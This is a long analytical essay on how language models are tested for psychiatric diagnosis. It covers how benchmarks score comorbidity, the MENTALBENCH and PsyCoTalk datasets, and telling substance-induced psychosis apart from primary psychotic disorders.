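Choosing a reference diagnosis to test any diagnostician, human or machine, also means choosing a view of comorbidity. Under DSM-5-TR, the reference for the driver would probably list all three disorders. A casebook written for DSM-IV would leave out generalised anxiety. A hospital record might list only PTSD, because clinicians seem reluctant to record comorbid diagnoses (van Oudheusden, Meynen and van Balkom, 2015, *Psychiatric comorbidity*).

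A model that lists all three disorders has a positive predictive value of 100% against the first reference, 67% against the second and 33% against the third. A model that lists only PTSD has a sensitivity of 33%, 50% and 100% against the same references. The first model looks perfect and the second seems to miss two of the driver's three disorders under DSM-5-TR, but against the hospital record the first seems prone to overdiagnosis and the second seems to miss nothing.

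## Can models tell two disorders from one that explains everything?

If a man has been low for two months and meets the criteria for a major depressive episode, the right diagnosis still depends on what else is in his notes.

| What the notes add | Correct answer | What a clinician does next |
|---|---|---|
| Since his twenties he has had sudden panic attacks and a constant fear of the next one, even in years when his mood was good | Major depressive disorder and panic disorder | Treats both |
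| Two years ago he had a full manic episode | Bipolar I disorder, which replaces major depressive disorder | Treats bipolar disorder |
| Two years ago he had "a wild spring", with no details | Major depressive disorder or a bipolar disorder | Asks about that spring |

Theories of comorbidity disagree about patients like the bus driver, but these three are fairly easy to tell apart. A test can still fail to distinguish them, because most scoring methods record only the names of the diagnoses a model lists. Two names could mean that the man has both disorders or that he has one or the other.

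### How MENTALBENCH builds its cases

*MENTALBENCH* uses 24,750 synthetic cases to test how models choose between one diagnosis and two. In its map of DSM-5 rules, each entry for telling two disorders apart gives a trigger (the finding that makes a clinician consider the second disorder) and a rule for choosing between them. For major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, the trigger is manic symptoms, and the rule is that a full manic episode, past or present, makes the diagnosis bipolar I disorder.

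Language models from three families then wrote four types of case from the map:

- 1,725 chart summaries in clinical language, each meeting all the criteria for one disorder.
- 3,450 accounts in a patient's own words, which leave out some symptoms but still point to one disorder.
- 6,525 two-answer cases, which contain the trigger for a pair of disorders but not the fact that decides between them. The answer key lists both.
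- 13,050 one-answer cases, which cover the same pairs and include the deciding fact.

Every case comes with four options. For the chart summaries and patient accounts, the model picks one. For the other two types, it may pick one or more and gets credit only if its choices match the answer key exactly, so a random guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being right.

| Model | Chart summaries | Patient accounts | Two-answer cases | One-answer cases | Overall |
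|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 235B (open) | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% | 47% |

More than half of the cases come from the hard pairs and have only one correct diagnosis, so the overall score favours models that usually name a single disorder. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025.

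### Too many answers or too few

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored on average 23 points higher on two-answer cases than on one-answer cases, while closed models, which companies offer only as a service, scored 40 points lower.

Open models tend to keep diagnoses that they should exclude. In cases with one correct diagnosis, Qwen 3 235B included that diagnosis 96% of the time but gave it alone only 29% of the time. In about two thirds of these cases, it added at least one wrong diagnosis. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, gave the correct diagnosis alone in 9% of them.

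Closed models tend to settle on one diagnosis before the evidence justifies it. In cases with two correct diagnoses, 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices were correct, but it named only 58% of the correct diagnoses. A model that always named exactly one of the two would name 50%.

These may be two versions of the same failure. If a model named both disorders in a fixed share of cases, whatever the evidence, and always picked the right one when it named only one, its scores on the two types of case would add up to 100%. A model that used the deciding fact perfectly would reach a total of 200%. GPT-5.1's scores add up to 93%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 95% and Qwen's to 83%, and none of the 22 models reaches 100%. Other mistakes also lower the total, so this does not prove that the models ignore the deciding fact. But the number of diagnoses a model gives seems to depend more on the model than on the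 patient.

The team's experiment with instructions supports this. They ran the one-answer cases with three prompts, which told the models to choose all the diagnoses that applied, to choose one or more, or to choose only one. Every model did well when told to choose only one and much worse with the other two prompts. So the models can usually pick the right disorder out of four, but they are bad at deciding whether to add another.

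The instruction to give a single diagnosis helped because it told the model how many diagnoses were correct. Nobody knows that about a new patient, so the result is not a reason for clinicians to ask for a single diagnosis. Doing so would also make a model leave out the panic disorder of the man in the first row.

### A choice between two disorders is not comorbidity

The paper describes the closed models' errors on two-answer cases as "missing valid comorbidities". I think this is wrong, because the two-answer cases do not describe patients with two disorders. The prompt for writing them required a scenario in which "a definitive diagnosis is IMPOSSIBLE" and the patient lacks definitive criteria for either disorder. In one published example, a patient has had depressed mood, slowness or agitation, guilt and suicidal thoughts for five months, along with unspecified manic symptoms. The key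 lists major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, but under the rule in the team's own map, nobody can have both. As with the man with the wild spring, a clinician should ask this patient about mania, not treat two illnesses.

The team acknowledges elsewhere that its cases do not fully capture comorbidity.

This changes how to read the closed models' low scores. The prompt told them to decide "whether a single diagnosis or multiple diagnoses are correct", and a model that correctly applied the rule that bipolar I disorder excludes major depressive disorder would name only one. The team also had a prompt asking which diagnoses were "consistent with the patient's presentation", which fits the two-answer key better, but the main results do not use it. The closed models were still wrong to commit to one diagnosis, since any single answer to such a case is a guess. However, the format did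 not let them answer that it was one of the two and that they would need to ask about mania.

Other pairs on the map can occur together, and some of their answer keys are doubtful too. The key for one published case lists both schizophrenia and PTSD, which is triggered by a traumatic event. The patient feels something crawling under the skin and is convinced that a colleague is sending secret signs of love. The account never mentions a trauma or otherwise suggests PTSD, yet a model that answers only "schizophrenia" gets no credit.

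A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist rated a sample of 220 cases and gave the two-answer cases 4.2 and 4.0 out of 5 for diagnostic validity, the lowest marks of the four types. Those are still good marks, so cases as flawed as this one are probably a minority.

A better scoring method would record whether a model gives two diagnoses as comorbid or as alternatives. Presacan and colleagues did something close to this in Safe-Psych, where the scoring prompt counted "MDD with comorbid GAD" (major depressive disorder with generalised anxiety disorder) as a committed answer and "could be X or Y" as an undecided one. A test that made this distinction could give credit for alternative diagnoses for the man with the wild spring and comorbid diagnoses for the man with panic attacks.

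### When psychosis and mood episodes come together

The one-answer cases show which disorders models confuse even when they have the deciding fact. *MENTALBENCH* found a great deal of confusion among schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar I disorder with psychotic features. A patient with both psychosis and mania might seem to have schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but the DSM usually gives one diagnosis, which depends on timing:

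- If the psychosis occurs only during mood episodes, the diagnosis is bipolar I disorder with psychotic features.
- If the psychosis also lasts at least two weeks without a mood episode, and mood episodes take up most of the illness, it is schizoaffective disorder.
- If mood episodes take up only a small part of the illness, it is schizophrenia.

Two published cases show how little text may separate such diagnoses. In both, a depressed nurse believes they have special healing powers and smells something rotting that nobody else notices. In one version, the belief and the smell are present every day, whatever the nurse's mood, and the answer key lists schizophrenia. In the other, they disappear on good days, and the key lists major depressive disorder with psychotic features.

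The answer to the first version, schizophrenia, is also debatable. The nurse has been ill for only about two months, so schizophreniform disorder would be the better DSM diagnosis. The benchmark's 23 disorders don't include it, and schizophrenia is the closest available answer.

Models often confused major depressive disorder with adjustment disorder and bipolar disorder. They also did badly at recognising persistent depressive disorder, which depends on how long the low mood has lasted. The team notes that earlier studies rarely covered schizoaffective disorder. That could help explain why models struggle with it, but difficulty with timing is a more likely cause, because timing also matters in diagnosing depressive disorders, which researchers have studied heavily.

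### Early tests of depression with anxiety

Tests using cases with two disorders are less common. In *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (2023), Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 gave the correct diagnosis for 31 of 40 case studies. In 24 of the cases, the reference answer included an additional diagnosis or a modifier, such as "with psychotic features". The model got only five of these right. The results do not separate second disorders from modifiers, so we can't tell how often it missed a comorbid disorder.

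Hengle, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Still Not Quite There!*, tested models on 2,876 Reddit posts. Two psychologists read each post with no other information about the writer and judged whether it indicated depression, anxiety, both or neither. A third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well about depression (kappa = 0.62) and less well about anxiety (0.44).

When the models judged depression and anxiety together, none had an F1 score above 72%. F1 is high only if sensitivity and PPV are both high. GPT-4's sensitivity was 97% but its PPV was only 56%, so it rarely missed a condition but often added one. The pattern was similar when it judged anxiety alone, with a sensitivity of 83% and a PPV of 53%. GPT-3.5's PPV was much lower, at 29%.

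GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 misjudged the same 761 posts on depression, and in 719 of those they identified depression where the psychologists had not. The models often failed to tell past from present depression.

Hengle and colleagues tested whether models find signs of two conditions in a text, but did not establish whether the writer had two disorders. A depressed person who writes about dreading the next day may be labeled with both depression and anxiety, even if a clinician would regard the dread as part of the depression. The psychologists could not apply the exclusion rules, because a single post rarely includes the duration of symptoms or the writer's history. The models are also old, so we cannot tell from these results how often current models find anxiety where there is none.

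### PsyCoTalk and its six combinations

Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*, created PsyCoTalk, a set of 3,000 psychiatric interviews in Chinese. Every simulated patient has two or three of four disorders: major depressive disorder, an anxiety disorder, bipolar disorder and ADHD.

The reference diagnoses come from Reddit users who wrote that they had several disorders. GPT-4o-mini turned the posts of 502 such users into synthetic medical records. Language models then played the doctor and the patient, using questions based on the SCID-5, a structured interview that researchers use to make DSM-5 diagnoses. The simulated patient denied any symptom that was missing from the record or contradicted the provisional diagnosis. Psychiatrists reviewed samples of the records and rated 50 interviews, but no psychiatrist had examined the Reddit users themselves.

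The models did badly when they had to name the exact combination of disorders. Qwen2.5-72B got it right 22% of the time without guidance and 31% when it followed the structured interview. On a sample of 200 cases, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were both right less than 10% of the time.

Even 31% is a weak result. Anxiety with depression accounts for 141 of the 502 records, so a program that always gave this diagnosis would score 28% if the test cases had the same mix as the records. Unaided, Qwen scored lower than that.

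The scores for individual disorders are higher, with an F1 of 0.92 for depression, but a program that diagnosed depression in everyone would do just as well because most of the records include it. The table shows this comparison for all four disorders, again assuming the same mix.

| Disorder | Share of records that include it | F1 from diagnosing it in everyone | F1 that Wan and colleagues report |
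|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 89% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Anxiety disorder | 72% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| ADHD | 44% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Bipolar disorder | 28% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

F1 tends to be lower for less common disorders, so ADHD and bipolar disorder would tend to score lower than the more common disorders in the table even if they were no harder to diagnose. Wan and colleagues suggest that the two scored lower because they are harder to diagnose, which may also be true.

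The reference diagnoses also break the DSM rule that excludes major depressive disorder in people with bipolar disorder. Two of the six combinations, covering 139 of the 502 records, include both disorders. A model that applied the rule would leave out major depressive disorder and be marked wrong against PsyCoTalk's labels. The users may have been diagnosed with depression first and bipolar disorder later, and mentioned both. Or "depression" may mean a depressive episode, which most people with bipolar disorder have at some point. Either way, the two labels describe one disorder, although 73 of the 139 patients also have an anxiety disorder.

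### When the number of conditions is certain

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses constructed patients with a known number of conditions, which avoids doubts about the reference diagnoses. The cases come from general medicine, not psychiatry, with 800 from a decision guide for treating children and 800 from a database of synthetic patients. Equal numbers of patients have one, two, three and four conditions, and each patient also has one or two unrelated complaints.

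The table shows how often two models named exactly the right set for patients from the database.

| Conditions | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, interview | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| Two | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| Three | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The records contained enough information to do much better, since logistic regression, a simple statistical method, recovered between 79% and 99% of the sets from them. But logistic regression has to be trained on examples first, and the language models were given no practice cases of this kind.

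Telling the models how many conditions each patient had did not close the gap. In *MENTALBENCH*, by contrast, models did well once told to give one answer, probably because they had only four options, one of which was correct. When a patient has several conditions, a model has to find all of them.

Kesmen and colleagues investigated why GPT-5.6 missed second conditions. They ran two consultations for each patient, one opening with the findings of one condition and the other with those of the second. The model settled on whichever condition the opening suggested and kept asking about it. It found the other condition mainly when a finding it had already seen pointed to it, and asking more questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses.

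If models do the same in psychiatry, the order in which a patient tells their story could change the diagnosis. The bus driver might be diagnosed with PTSD if he began with the attack and depression if he began with his tiredness. Nobody has shown this for psychiatric cases, but it would be easy to test by reordering the paragraphs of a case narrative.

### One label per patient

Many psychiatric benchmarks leave out comorbidity. Sun and colleagues excluded records with more than one disorder "to ensure label clarity", so their results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply only to patients with a single diagnosis. In MIND, Li and colleagues had models choose among four categories, including mixed anxiety and depression, so a model could label the combination without deciding whether the patient had two disorders. *PsychBench* (2025) requires three diagnoses for each patient, but two of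 them are alternatives for the model to rule out. Fong's team scored only the main diagnosis.

Psychiatrists often disagree about second diagnoses, so limiting each case to one diagnosis makes a benchmark's labels more reliable and its results easier to interpret. But this excludes many patients. Wan and colleagues compared their dialogues with real ones from 1,731 patients, of whom 40.7% had more than one disorder. A single-label benchmark cannot show whether a model would miss a second disorder in these patients or divide one illness into several.

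A benchmark that gives credit for any one correct diagnosis would make the patients with the most conditions look easiest to diagnose, even if its reference answers list every condition. In *CLIMB*, the more conditions a patient had, the more likely models were to name at least one, because there were more ways to be right, and the less likely they were to name them all.

Single-label scoring could also hide the harm from a method that shortens lists of diagnoses. The self-verification check that Sarma and colleagues tested removed slightly more correct diagnoses than wrong ones from o3-pro's lists. If a benchmark scored only the main diagnosis, deleting a correct second one would not lower the model's score.

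## Can models diagnose psychosis in someone who uses drugs?

A man of 24 has heard threatening voices for three weeks and believes that people are following him. He used cannabis and methamphetamine every day until five days ago. There are three reasonable answers to what is wrong with him:

- The drugs caused the psychosis, and it should fade now that he has stopped.
- He has a primary psychotic disorder, which is a psychotic illness such as schizophrenia that no substance or medical condition caused, and he also uses drugs.
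- It is too early to tell.

When someone who uses drugs has psychosis, a diagnostician has to decide whether the drugs caused it or the person also has a separate psychotic disorder, often before the evidence that would settle the question exists. This is a common problem for psychiatrists. According to *Diagnosing Psychotic Disorders in the Emergency Department*, up to half of the patients who come to psychiatric emergency departments misuse substances, and many arrive intoxicated.

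### What DSM-5-TR requires

Substance-induced psychotic disorder has five criteria in DSM-5-TR, most of which Empendium lists:

- A. The patient has delusions, hallucinations or both.
- B. The symptoms began during or soon after intoxication, withdrawal or exposure to a medication, and the substance is capable of producing them.
- C. An independent psychotic disorder does not explain the symptoms better.
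- D. The symptoms do not occur only during delirium, a state of acute confusion.
- E. The symptoms cause significant distress or impairment.

Most of the difficult cases depend on Criterion C, the exclusion rule. The manual's examples of evidence for an independent disorder are symptoms that started before the drug use, symptoms that lasted a substantial time (about a month) after severe intoxication or acute withdrawal ended, and earlier episodes unrelated to drugs.

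The symptoms must also go beyond the drug's usual effects, as Keshavan explains in *Substance- or Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder*. Someone who sees patterns on the wall after taking LSD, and knows the drug is causing them, is intoxicated and does not have a psychotic disorder.

The one-month guideline fits some drugs badly. Keshavan notes that psychosis from amphetamines, cocaine or phencyclidine (PCP) can last many weeks. ICD-10 allows more time, requiring symptoms to partly clear within one month and fully clear within six (Weibell, Joa and colleagues, 2013, *Treated incidence and baseline characteristics of substance induced psychosis*).

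### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows what happens to the man's diagnosis under DSM-5-TR when one part of his story changes.

| Change to the story | Why it matters | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | The symptoms began while he was using drugs that can cause them, and he has been off them for only five days | Substance-induced psychotic disorder, provisionally |
| He had heard voices for a year before he first tried either drug | The symptoms came before the drug use | A primary psychotic disorder, quite possibly schizophrenia |
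| He still has all his symptoms six weeks after stopping | The symptoms have outlasted the one-month guideline | A primary psychotic disorder, most likely schizophreniform disorder, since he has now been ill for about eight weeks |
| He is disoriented, his attention comes and goes, and he hears voices only in this state | The symptoms occur only during delirium | Delirium, with no separate psychotic disorder |
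| He heard voices only for a few hours after each dose and knew that the drug was causing them | He never lost touch with reality | Drug intoxication with perceptual disturbances |

In every version he may also have a drug use disorder, which requires at least two signs of problematic use within a year, such as craving or failed attempts to cut down. Daily use makes the disorder likely but is not enough to diagnose it. So an answer of only "substance-induced psychotic disorder" to the first version, or only "schizophrenia" to the second, could be incomplete.

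Delirium is the most urgent possibility. Cannabis and methamphetamine are unlikely to cause delirium five days after the last dose, so a doctor would look for an infection, a head injury, or withdrawal from alcohol or sedatives that the patient had not mentioned.

Experts do not entirely agree on the diagnosis even for the unchanged story. *Stability of early-phase primary psychotic disorders with concurrent substance use* (Caton, Hasin and colleagues, 2007) describes substance-induced psychosis as the default under DSM-IV when there is too little evidence of a primary disorder. Weibell and colleagues describe the default as "psychosis not otherwise specified", which does not specify a cause. DSM-5-TR has a similar unspecified category. An answer key could reasonably contain either diagnosis, and a model that gave the other would be marked wrong.

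In the six-week version of the case, the diagnosis depends on the classification system. If the patient's voices have become fainter, ICD-10 still allows a diagnosis of drug-induced psychosis, whereas the DSM guideline points to a primary disorder. Because he used methamphetamine, a cautious psychiatrist using the DSM might wait longer before deciding.

### The facts that settle the question

Symptoms are a poor guide to whether a psychosis is drug-induced or primary. *Substance-Induced Psychoses* (Fiorentini, Cantù and colleagues, 2021) describes a systematic review of six studies that found few consistent differences between the two. People with drug-induced psychosis tended to have more insight, more depression and anxiety, and fewer relatives with psychosis. They also had fewer hallucinations and delusions, but Weibell and colleagues found the opposite when they compared such patients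 in Norway with primary psychosis patients who did not misuse drugs. *Structural Neuroimaging in Substance-Induced Psychosis* (Atmaca and Tabara, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and concluded that the brain changes are also largely similar to those in primary psychoses.

The most useful evidence is a timeline showing when the man first had odd experiences, when he started using drugs heavily, and whether the voices went away whenever he stopped. The dates are hard to establish because primary psychotic disorders often begin gradually, with months of withdrawal from friends and trouble at work. Keshavan also points out that some young people start using drugs during the early stages of schizophrenia. Drug use that began before the man first heard voices therefore does not prove that drugs caused them.

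A urine test can show that someone used a drug, but not that the drug caused the psychosis. *Substance Use Disorders and the Psychosis Spectrum* (Paparrigopoulos, Mellos and Tzagarakis, 2026) describes it as a common mistake to blame drugs for a primary psychosis solely because a test was positive. Tests detect LSD for hours, cocaine for days and cannabis for weeks. Standard tests may miss newer synthetic drugs. The man could easily test positive for cannabis and negative for methamphetamine, even though methamphetamine is the more likely cause if he took a lot of it.

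Relatives may remember a change in the patient's behaviour that he doesn't, and they can report whether mental illness runs in the family. Finally, the psychiatrist can wait before making a diagnosis. Where possible, Weibell's team waited until patients who had been misusing drugs had been observed for more than four weeks without them. Even so, the team could not give a specific diagnosis to many of the primary psychosis patients who misused drugs. They put the share at 47%, but their counts for the other diagnoses leave only 11 of the 45 patients, or 24%.

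A narrative written on the day of admission cannot include what happens over the next month. It may also lack the timeline and the relatives' account if the patient came alone and was too frightened to talk. Later narratives repeat earlier diagnoses, which may be wrong. *Differenzialdiagnostische Unterscheidung zwischen substanzinduzierten und primären Psychosen* (Hirjak, Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a man whom doctors in Mannheim diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia in 2010, after he had taken cannabis and amphetamines. He took his medication for only three months, then finished school, trained as a mechanic and held a job for years. He had several short psychotic episodes, each after using drugs.

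In 2019 he returned to hospital, and his record said he had had schizophrenia for nine years. This time he stayed off drugs and recovered fully, and his doctors changed the diagnosis to substance-induced psychosis. A model given only his 2019 admission note could reasonably have repeated the schizophrenia diagnosis. The new diagnosis is not certain either, because he was on a high dose of an antipsychotic for at least part of his recovery. His years of work without medication are better evidence that drugs caused his psychosis.

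### How often clinicians get it right

*Diagnosing Psychotic Disorders in the Emergency Department* reports how well emergency psychiatrists diagnose psychosis on the first day in people who use drugs. Between 1998 and 2002, researchers recruited people with early psychosis and recent alcohol or drug use from five emergency departments in upper Manhattan. They interviewed 302 of these patients on entry, after six months and after a year, and tested their urine each time. Trained psychiatrists then used the whole year's information to reach a reference diagnosis, following a decision tree designed by Michael First, the psychiatrist who argued that true comorbidity is rare in psychiatry.

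The emergency diagnoses agreed only modestly with the reference diagnoses (kappa = 0.32). According to the reference, 101 patients had substance-induced psychosis. The emergency psychiatrists recognised 40 of them, diagnosed a primary disorder in 52 and left nine undecided. They recognised 167 of the 195 patients who had a primary disorder. They were right about 207 of the 302 patients, or 69%. Giving every patient a diagnosis of a primary disorder would have been right 65% of the time.

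The psychiatrists seem to have treated primary psychosis as the default, which reverses the DSM's approach. One reason may be that emergency clinicians often fail to ask about drugs. The study is more than 20 years old and comes from one part of one city, so the figures may differ today or elsewhere.

A structured interview that combines the patient's answers with medical records, urine tests and relatives' reports does much better. Caton and colleagues used one with patients recruited from the same emergency departments. In earlier research, repeated interviews of this kind agreed on whether a psychosis was primary or substance-induced with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86. Agreement between two interviews is easier to achieve than agreement with a diagnosis made a year later, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

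At the start, Caton's team found that patients with substance-induced psychosis more often had visual hallucinations, a drug use disorder and parents with drug or alcohol problems. They then followed 319 patients for a year. Of the 133 initially diagnosed with substance-induced psychosis, 34 (about a quarter) had a diagnosis of primary psychosis by the end. Most of these diagnoses changed within six months because the symptoms continued without drugs. Ten of the 34 (29%) had a parent who had received psychiatric treatment, compared with 7% of those whose diagnosis did not change.

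The team also reports that 89% of all the patients kept their original category, but this overstates how stable the distinction is, because the study's rules made a primary diagnosis permanent. No patient could change from primary to substance-induced, as the man in Mannheim did.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The table shows what followed the first diagnosis in the New York emergency study. It compares 56 patients wrongly diagnosed with primary psychosis (52 had substance-induced psychosis and four had no psychotic disorder) with 40 patients whose substance-induced psychosis the emergency psychiatrists recognised.

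| | Wrongly diagnosed with primary psychosis (56) | Correctly diagnosed with substance-induced psychosis (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 53 (95%) | 24 (60%) |
| Went home with an antipsychotic | 33 (59%) | 9 (23%) |
| Referred to treatment that covered drug use | 13 (23%) | 26 (65%) |

Long-term antipsychotics can cause diabetes and lasting involuntary movements, and a diagnosis of schizophrenia carries a stigma. The diagnosis also tends to persist. Of the 264 patients admitted to hospital, 76% left with the diagnosis they had received in the emergency department. The diagnosis may not have caused all the differences in the table, since the misdiagnosed patients may have looked more like people with schizophrenia. But symptom severity was not significantly related to admission.

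The opposite mistake leaves a psychotic illness without proper treatment. If the 24-year-old has schizophrenia and his doctors blame the drugs, they may send him home without medication and refer him to a drug clinic that does not treat psychosis. In the New York study, only 32% of patients with an emergency diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis received antipsychotics on discharge, compared with 80% of those diagnosed with primary psychosis.

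The diagnosis may matter less on the first night, because an agitated patient needs calming whatever the cause, and antipsychotics are a common treatment for both drug-induced and primary psychosis. But the evidence for them in drug-induced psychosis is limited. *Substance-Specific Treatment Responses and Resistance Patterns in Induced Psychoses* found only 17 studies from four decades, three of them randomised trials. In one of these trials, 89% of patients with methamphetamine psychosis recovered on quetiapine and 84% on haloperidol. Both groups received an antipsychotic, so the trial doesn't show how many would have recovered just by stopping methamphetamine.

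The diagnosis can also affect a person's liberty. When a German court finds that an offender was not criminally responsible, it can order addiction treatment, which usually lasts up to two years, or confinement in a psychiatric hospital, which has no fixed limit. Hirjak and colleagues explain that the distinction between drug-induced and primary psychosis helps courts choose between the two. It is not the only factor, and in a 2005 case Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld psychiatric confinement for a man with substance-induced psychosis because his episodes kept recurring.

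### How many later develop schizophrenia

A person correctly diagnosed with substance-induced psychosis may later receive a different diagnosis. Murrie and colleagues (2020) pooled 50 studies covering more than 40,000 people. About 25% of those with substance-induced psychosis were later diagnosed with schizophrenia (Psychiatric News, 2019). The rate depends strongly on the drug. The table compares the pooled rates, taken from a summary by the Australian research institute NeuRA (*Substance use*, 2020), with rates from two national registers.

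| Drug | Pooled studies: schizophrenia, about 4 years on average | Denmark: schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, up to 20 years | Norway: schizophrenia and related disorders, 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 34% | 47% | 36% |
| Hallucinogens | 26% | 28% | – |
| Amphetamines | 22% | 32% | – |
| Cocaine | – | 20% | – |
| Opioids | 12% | – | – |
| Alcohol | 10% | – | – |
| Sedatives | 9% | – | – |
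| Any substance | 25% | 32% | 28% |

The Danish rates by drug come from *Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5*, and the Norwegian rates come from Rognli's *The transition from cannabis induced psychosis to primary psychosis* (2025). The two sets of rates are not strictly comparable, because Rognli counted acute and transient psychotic disorder, which can be over within weeks, along with schizophrenia, and the Danish figures include bipolar disorder. Estimates for cannabis vary even more widely elsewhere, from 18% in Sweden to 46% in Finland. Hirjak and colleagues attribute most of the variation in such studies to how long researchers followed the patients and how broadly they defined the outcome.

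Drugs may not be the reason the risk of schizophrenia is so high after substance-induced psychosis. In the pooled studies, schizophrenia developed more often after a brief or atypical first psychosis (36%) than after substance-induced psychosis. The trial report *Transition rates to schizophrenia and early intervention effectiveness* gives the reverse order, with 20% after brief psychosis and 29% after substance-induced psychosis. Either way, a first psychosis of any kind is a reason for follow-up.

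Some of the people whose diagnosis changed to schizophrenia probably had it from the start. *What is the Link Between Substance-Induced Psychosis and Primary Psychotic Disorders?* suggests this for people with repeated emergency admissions for drug-induced psychosis, and it would explain why most of the changes of diagnosis in Caton's study came within six months. But in Denmark, half of the people who went from cannabis-induced psychosis to schizophrenia did so more than three years later, so they probably weren't all misdiagnosed. Drugs may have triggered a lasting illness in vulnerable people, or the same vulnerability may have led first to a drug-induced episode and later to schizophrenia. Rognli questions whether cannabis-induced psychosis is a valid diagnosis at all.

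These rates make a model harder to score. Suppose 100 patients leave hospital with a diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, and a model diagnoses all of them with schizophrenia. It would score 0% against the discharge diagnoses and about 25% against the patients' diagnoses four years later. But a later diagnosis of schizophrenia does not show that the model was right at discharge, since some of these patients will have developed schizophrenia afterwards.

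### What the tests of models show

There is very little direct evidence on models. Most of it comes from Safe-Psych, the Romanian test of whether models wait for enough information, in which Presacan and colleagues reported diagnostic accuracy by ICD-10 category. Accuracy was about 75% for schizophrenia (F20), and disorders due to alcohol (F10) were also among the six categories with the highest accuracy. Accuracy was below 10% for disorders due to the use of multiple drugs (F19).

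Presacan and colleagues warn that there were very few F19 cases, so these figures cannot establish that models recognise schizophrenia but overlook drugs. A score below 10% on a handful of patients is a poor estimate of how models would do on a hundred others.

F19 covers intoxication, dependence and withdrawal as well as psychosis, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with hallucinations or delusions. Some may also have been nearly right. If the reference for the 24-year-old were F19 and a model diagnosed a psychosis due to methamphetamine (F15), its answer would count as wrong even though it had correctly attributed the psychosis to drugs. When Presacan's team gave credit for any diagnosis in the right broad group, such as all disorders due to substances, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy rose from 60% to 86%.

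The good results are just as hard to interpret. The alcohol diagnoses in Safe-Psych were mostly dependence or harmful use, which a model can often recognise from a record of heavy drinking without judging whether alcohol caused a psychosis. The 75% for schizophrenia is a sensitivity, which would be 100% for a model that called every psychosis schizophrenia, so it does not show how often models diagnosed schizophrenia when drugs had caused the psychosis.

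The researchers also removed much of the information needed to answer this question when they prepared the notes. They left out admissions with inconsistent diagnoses, partly because a mismatch may indicate a substance-related case. So a patient who arrived with "schizophrenia" and left with "drug-induced psychosis" would probably not be in the test. They also deleted exact dates and references to relatives to protect privacy, which would weaken the timeline and the family history. Most of the Safe-Psych patients were women, whereas 70% of the Norwegian patients with substance-induced psychosis were men.

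Other tests largely avoid the problem. Sun and colleagues excluded records with more than one disorder, which would rule out anyone with recorded diagnoses of both schizophrenia and a drug use disorder. Wang and Jiang's question about the woman who refuses a urine test has no drug-induced option. *MENTALBENCH* found that models also confuse the psychotic disorders with one another, even when the case states the deciding fact. No published benchmark appears to test directly whether models can tell substance-induced from primary psychosis.

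Researchers could easily start such a test by writing a few dozen cases like the 24-year-old's, changing one fact at a time, and checking whether the diagnosis changes when it should. For the original case, the scoring should accept either a provisional diagnosis with a plan to reassess him in a month or an answer that leaves the cause open and includes questions about the missing facts. Safe-Psych's scoring instructions already contain a sample answer of the second kind. It lists brief psychotic disorder, schizophrenia and substance-induced psychosis as possibilities, followed by questions about how long the symptoms have lasted and what the patient has taken.

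A harder test could follow the design of the New York study. The psychiatrists who set its reference diagnoses worked from written summaries and week-by-week timelines of symptoms and drug use, without ever meeting the patients. A language model could read the same documents. Researchers could give a model only the emergency notes, then the whole year's file, and compare both answers with the reference. The model's main problem would be missing information if it did poorly only on the notes, and its reasoning if it did poorly on both.

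## Do results on written cases carry over to real patients?

Diagnosing from a vignette is several steps removed from diagnosing a real patient. A hospital record describes a real person, but a clinician has already interviewed them and written up the findings. A transcript keeps the patient's own words, but someone else chose the questions. A model that conducts the interview must choose the questions itself, and a person typing to a chatbot at home has no clinician. Researchers have tested models at each of these steps, but for most of the later ones they used actors, volunteers or simulated patients.

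### Nearly ten thousand hospital records

The largest test on real records is a Chinese study, *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It used the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six psychiatric centres. The notes covered the patient's age, sex, main complaint, history and psychiatric examination. In January 2025 the researchers gave each note to GPT-4.0, GPT-3.5 and GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Pairs of psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written which answer, compared the answers with the discharge diagnosis.

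GPT-4.0 gave exactly the right diagnosis for 71.7% of patients, GLM-4-Plus for 69.3% and GPT-3.5 for 68.8%. Another 16% of GPT-4.0's answers were close, such as "anxiety disorder" for generalised anxiety disorder. The table shows how often two of the models were exactly right in the larger diagnostic groups and in personality disorders.

| Main diagnosis at discharge | Patients | GPT-4.0 | GPT-3.5 |
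|---|---|---|---|
| Substance use disorders | 243 | 86% | 75% |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 2,470 | 77% | 74% |
| Mood disorders | 3,646 | 75% | 73% |
| Personality disorders | 86 | 69% | 23% |
| Anxiety and stress-related disorders | 1,991 | 68% | 69% |
| Dementia and other organic disorders | 597 | 66% | 57% |
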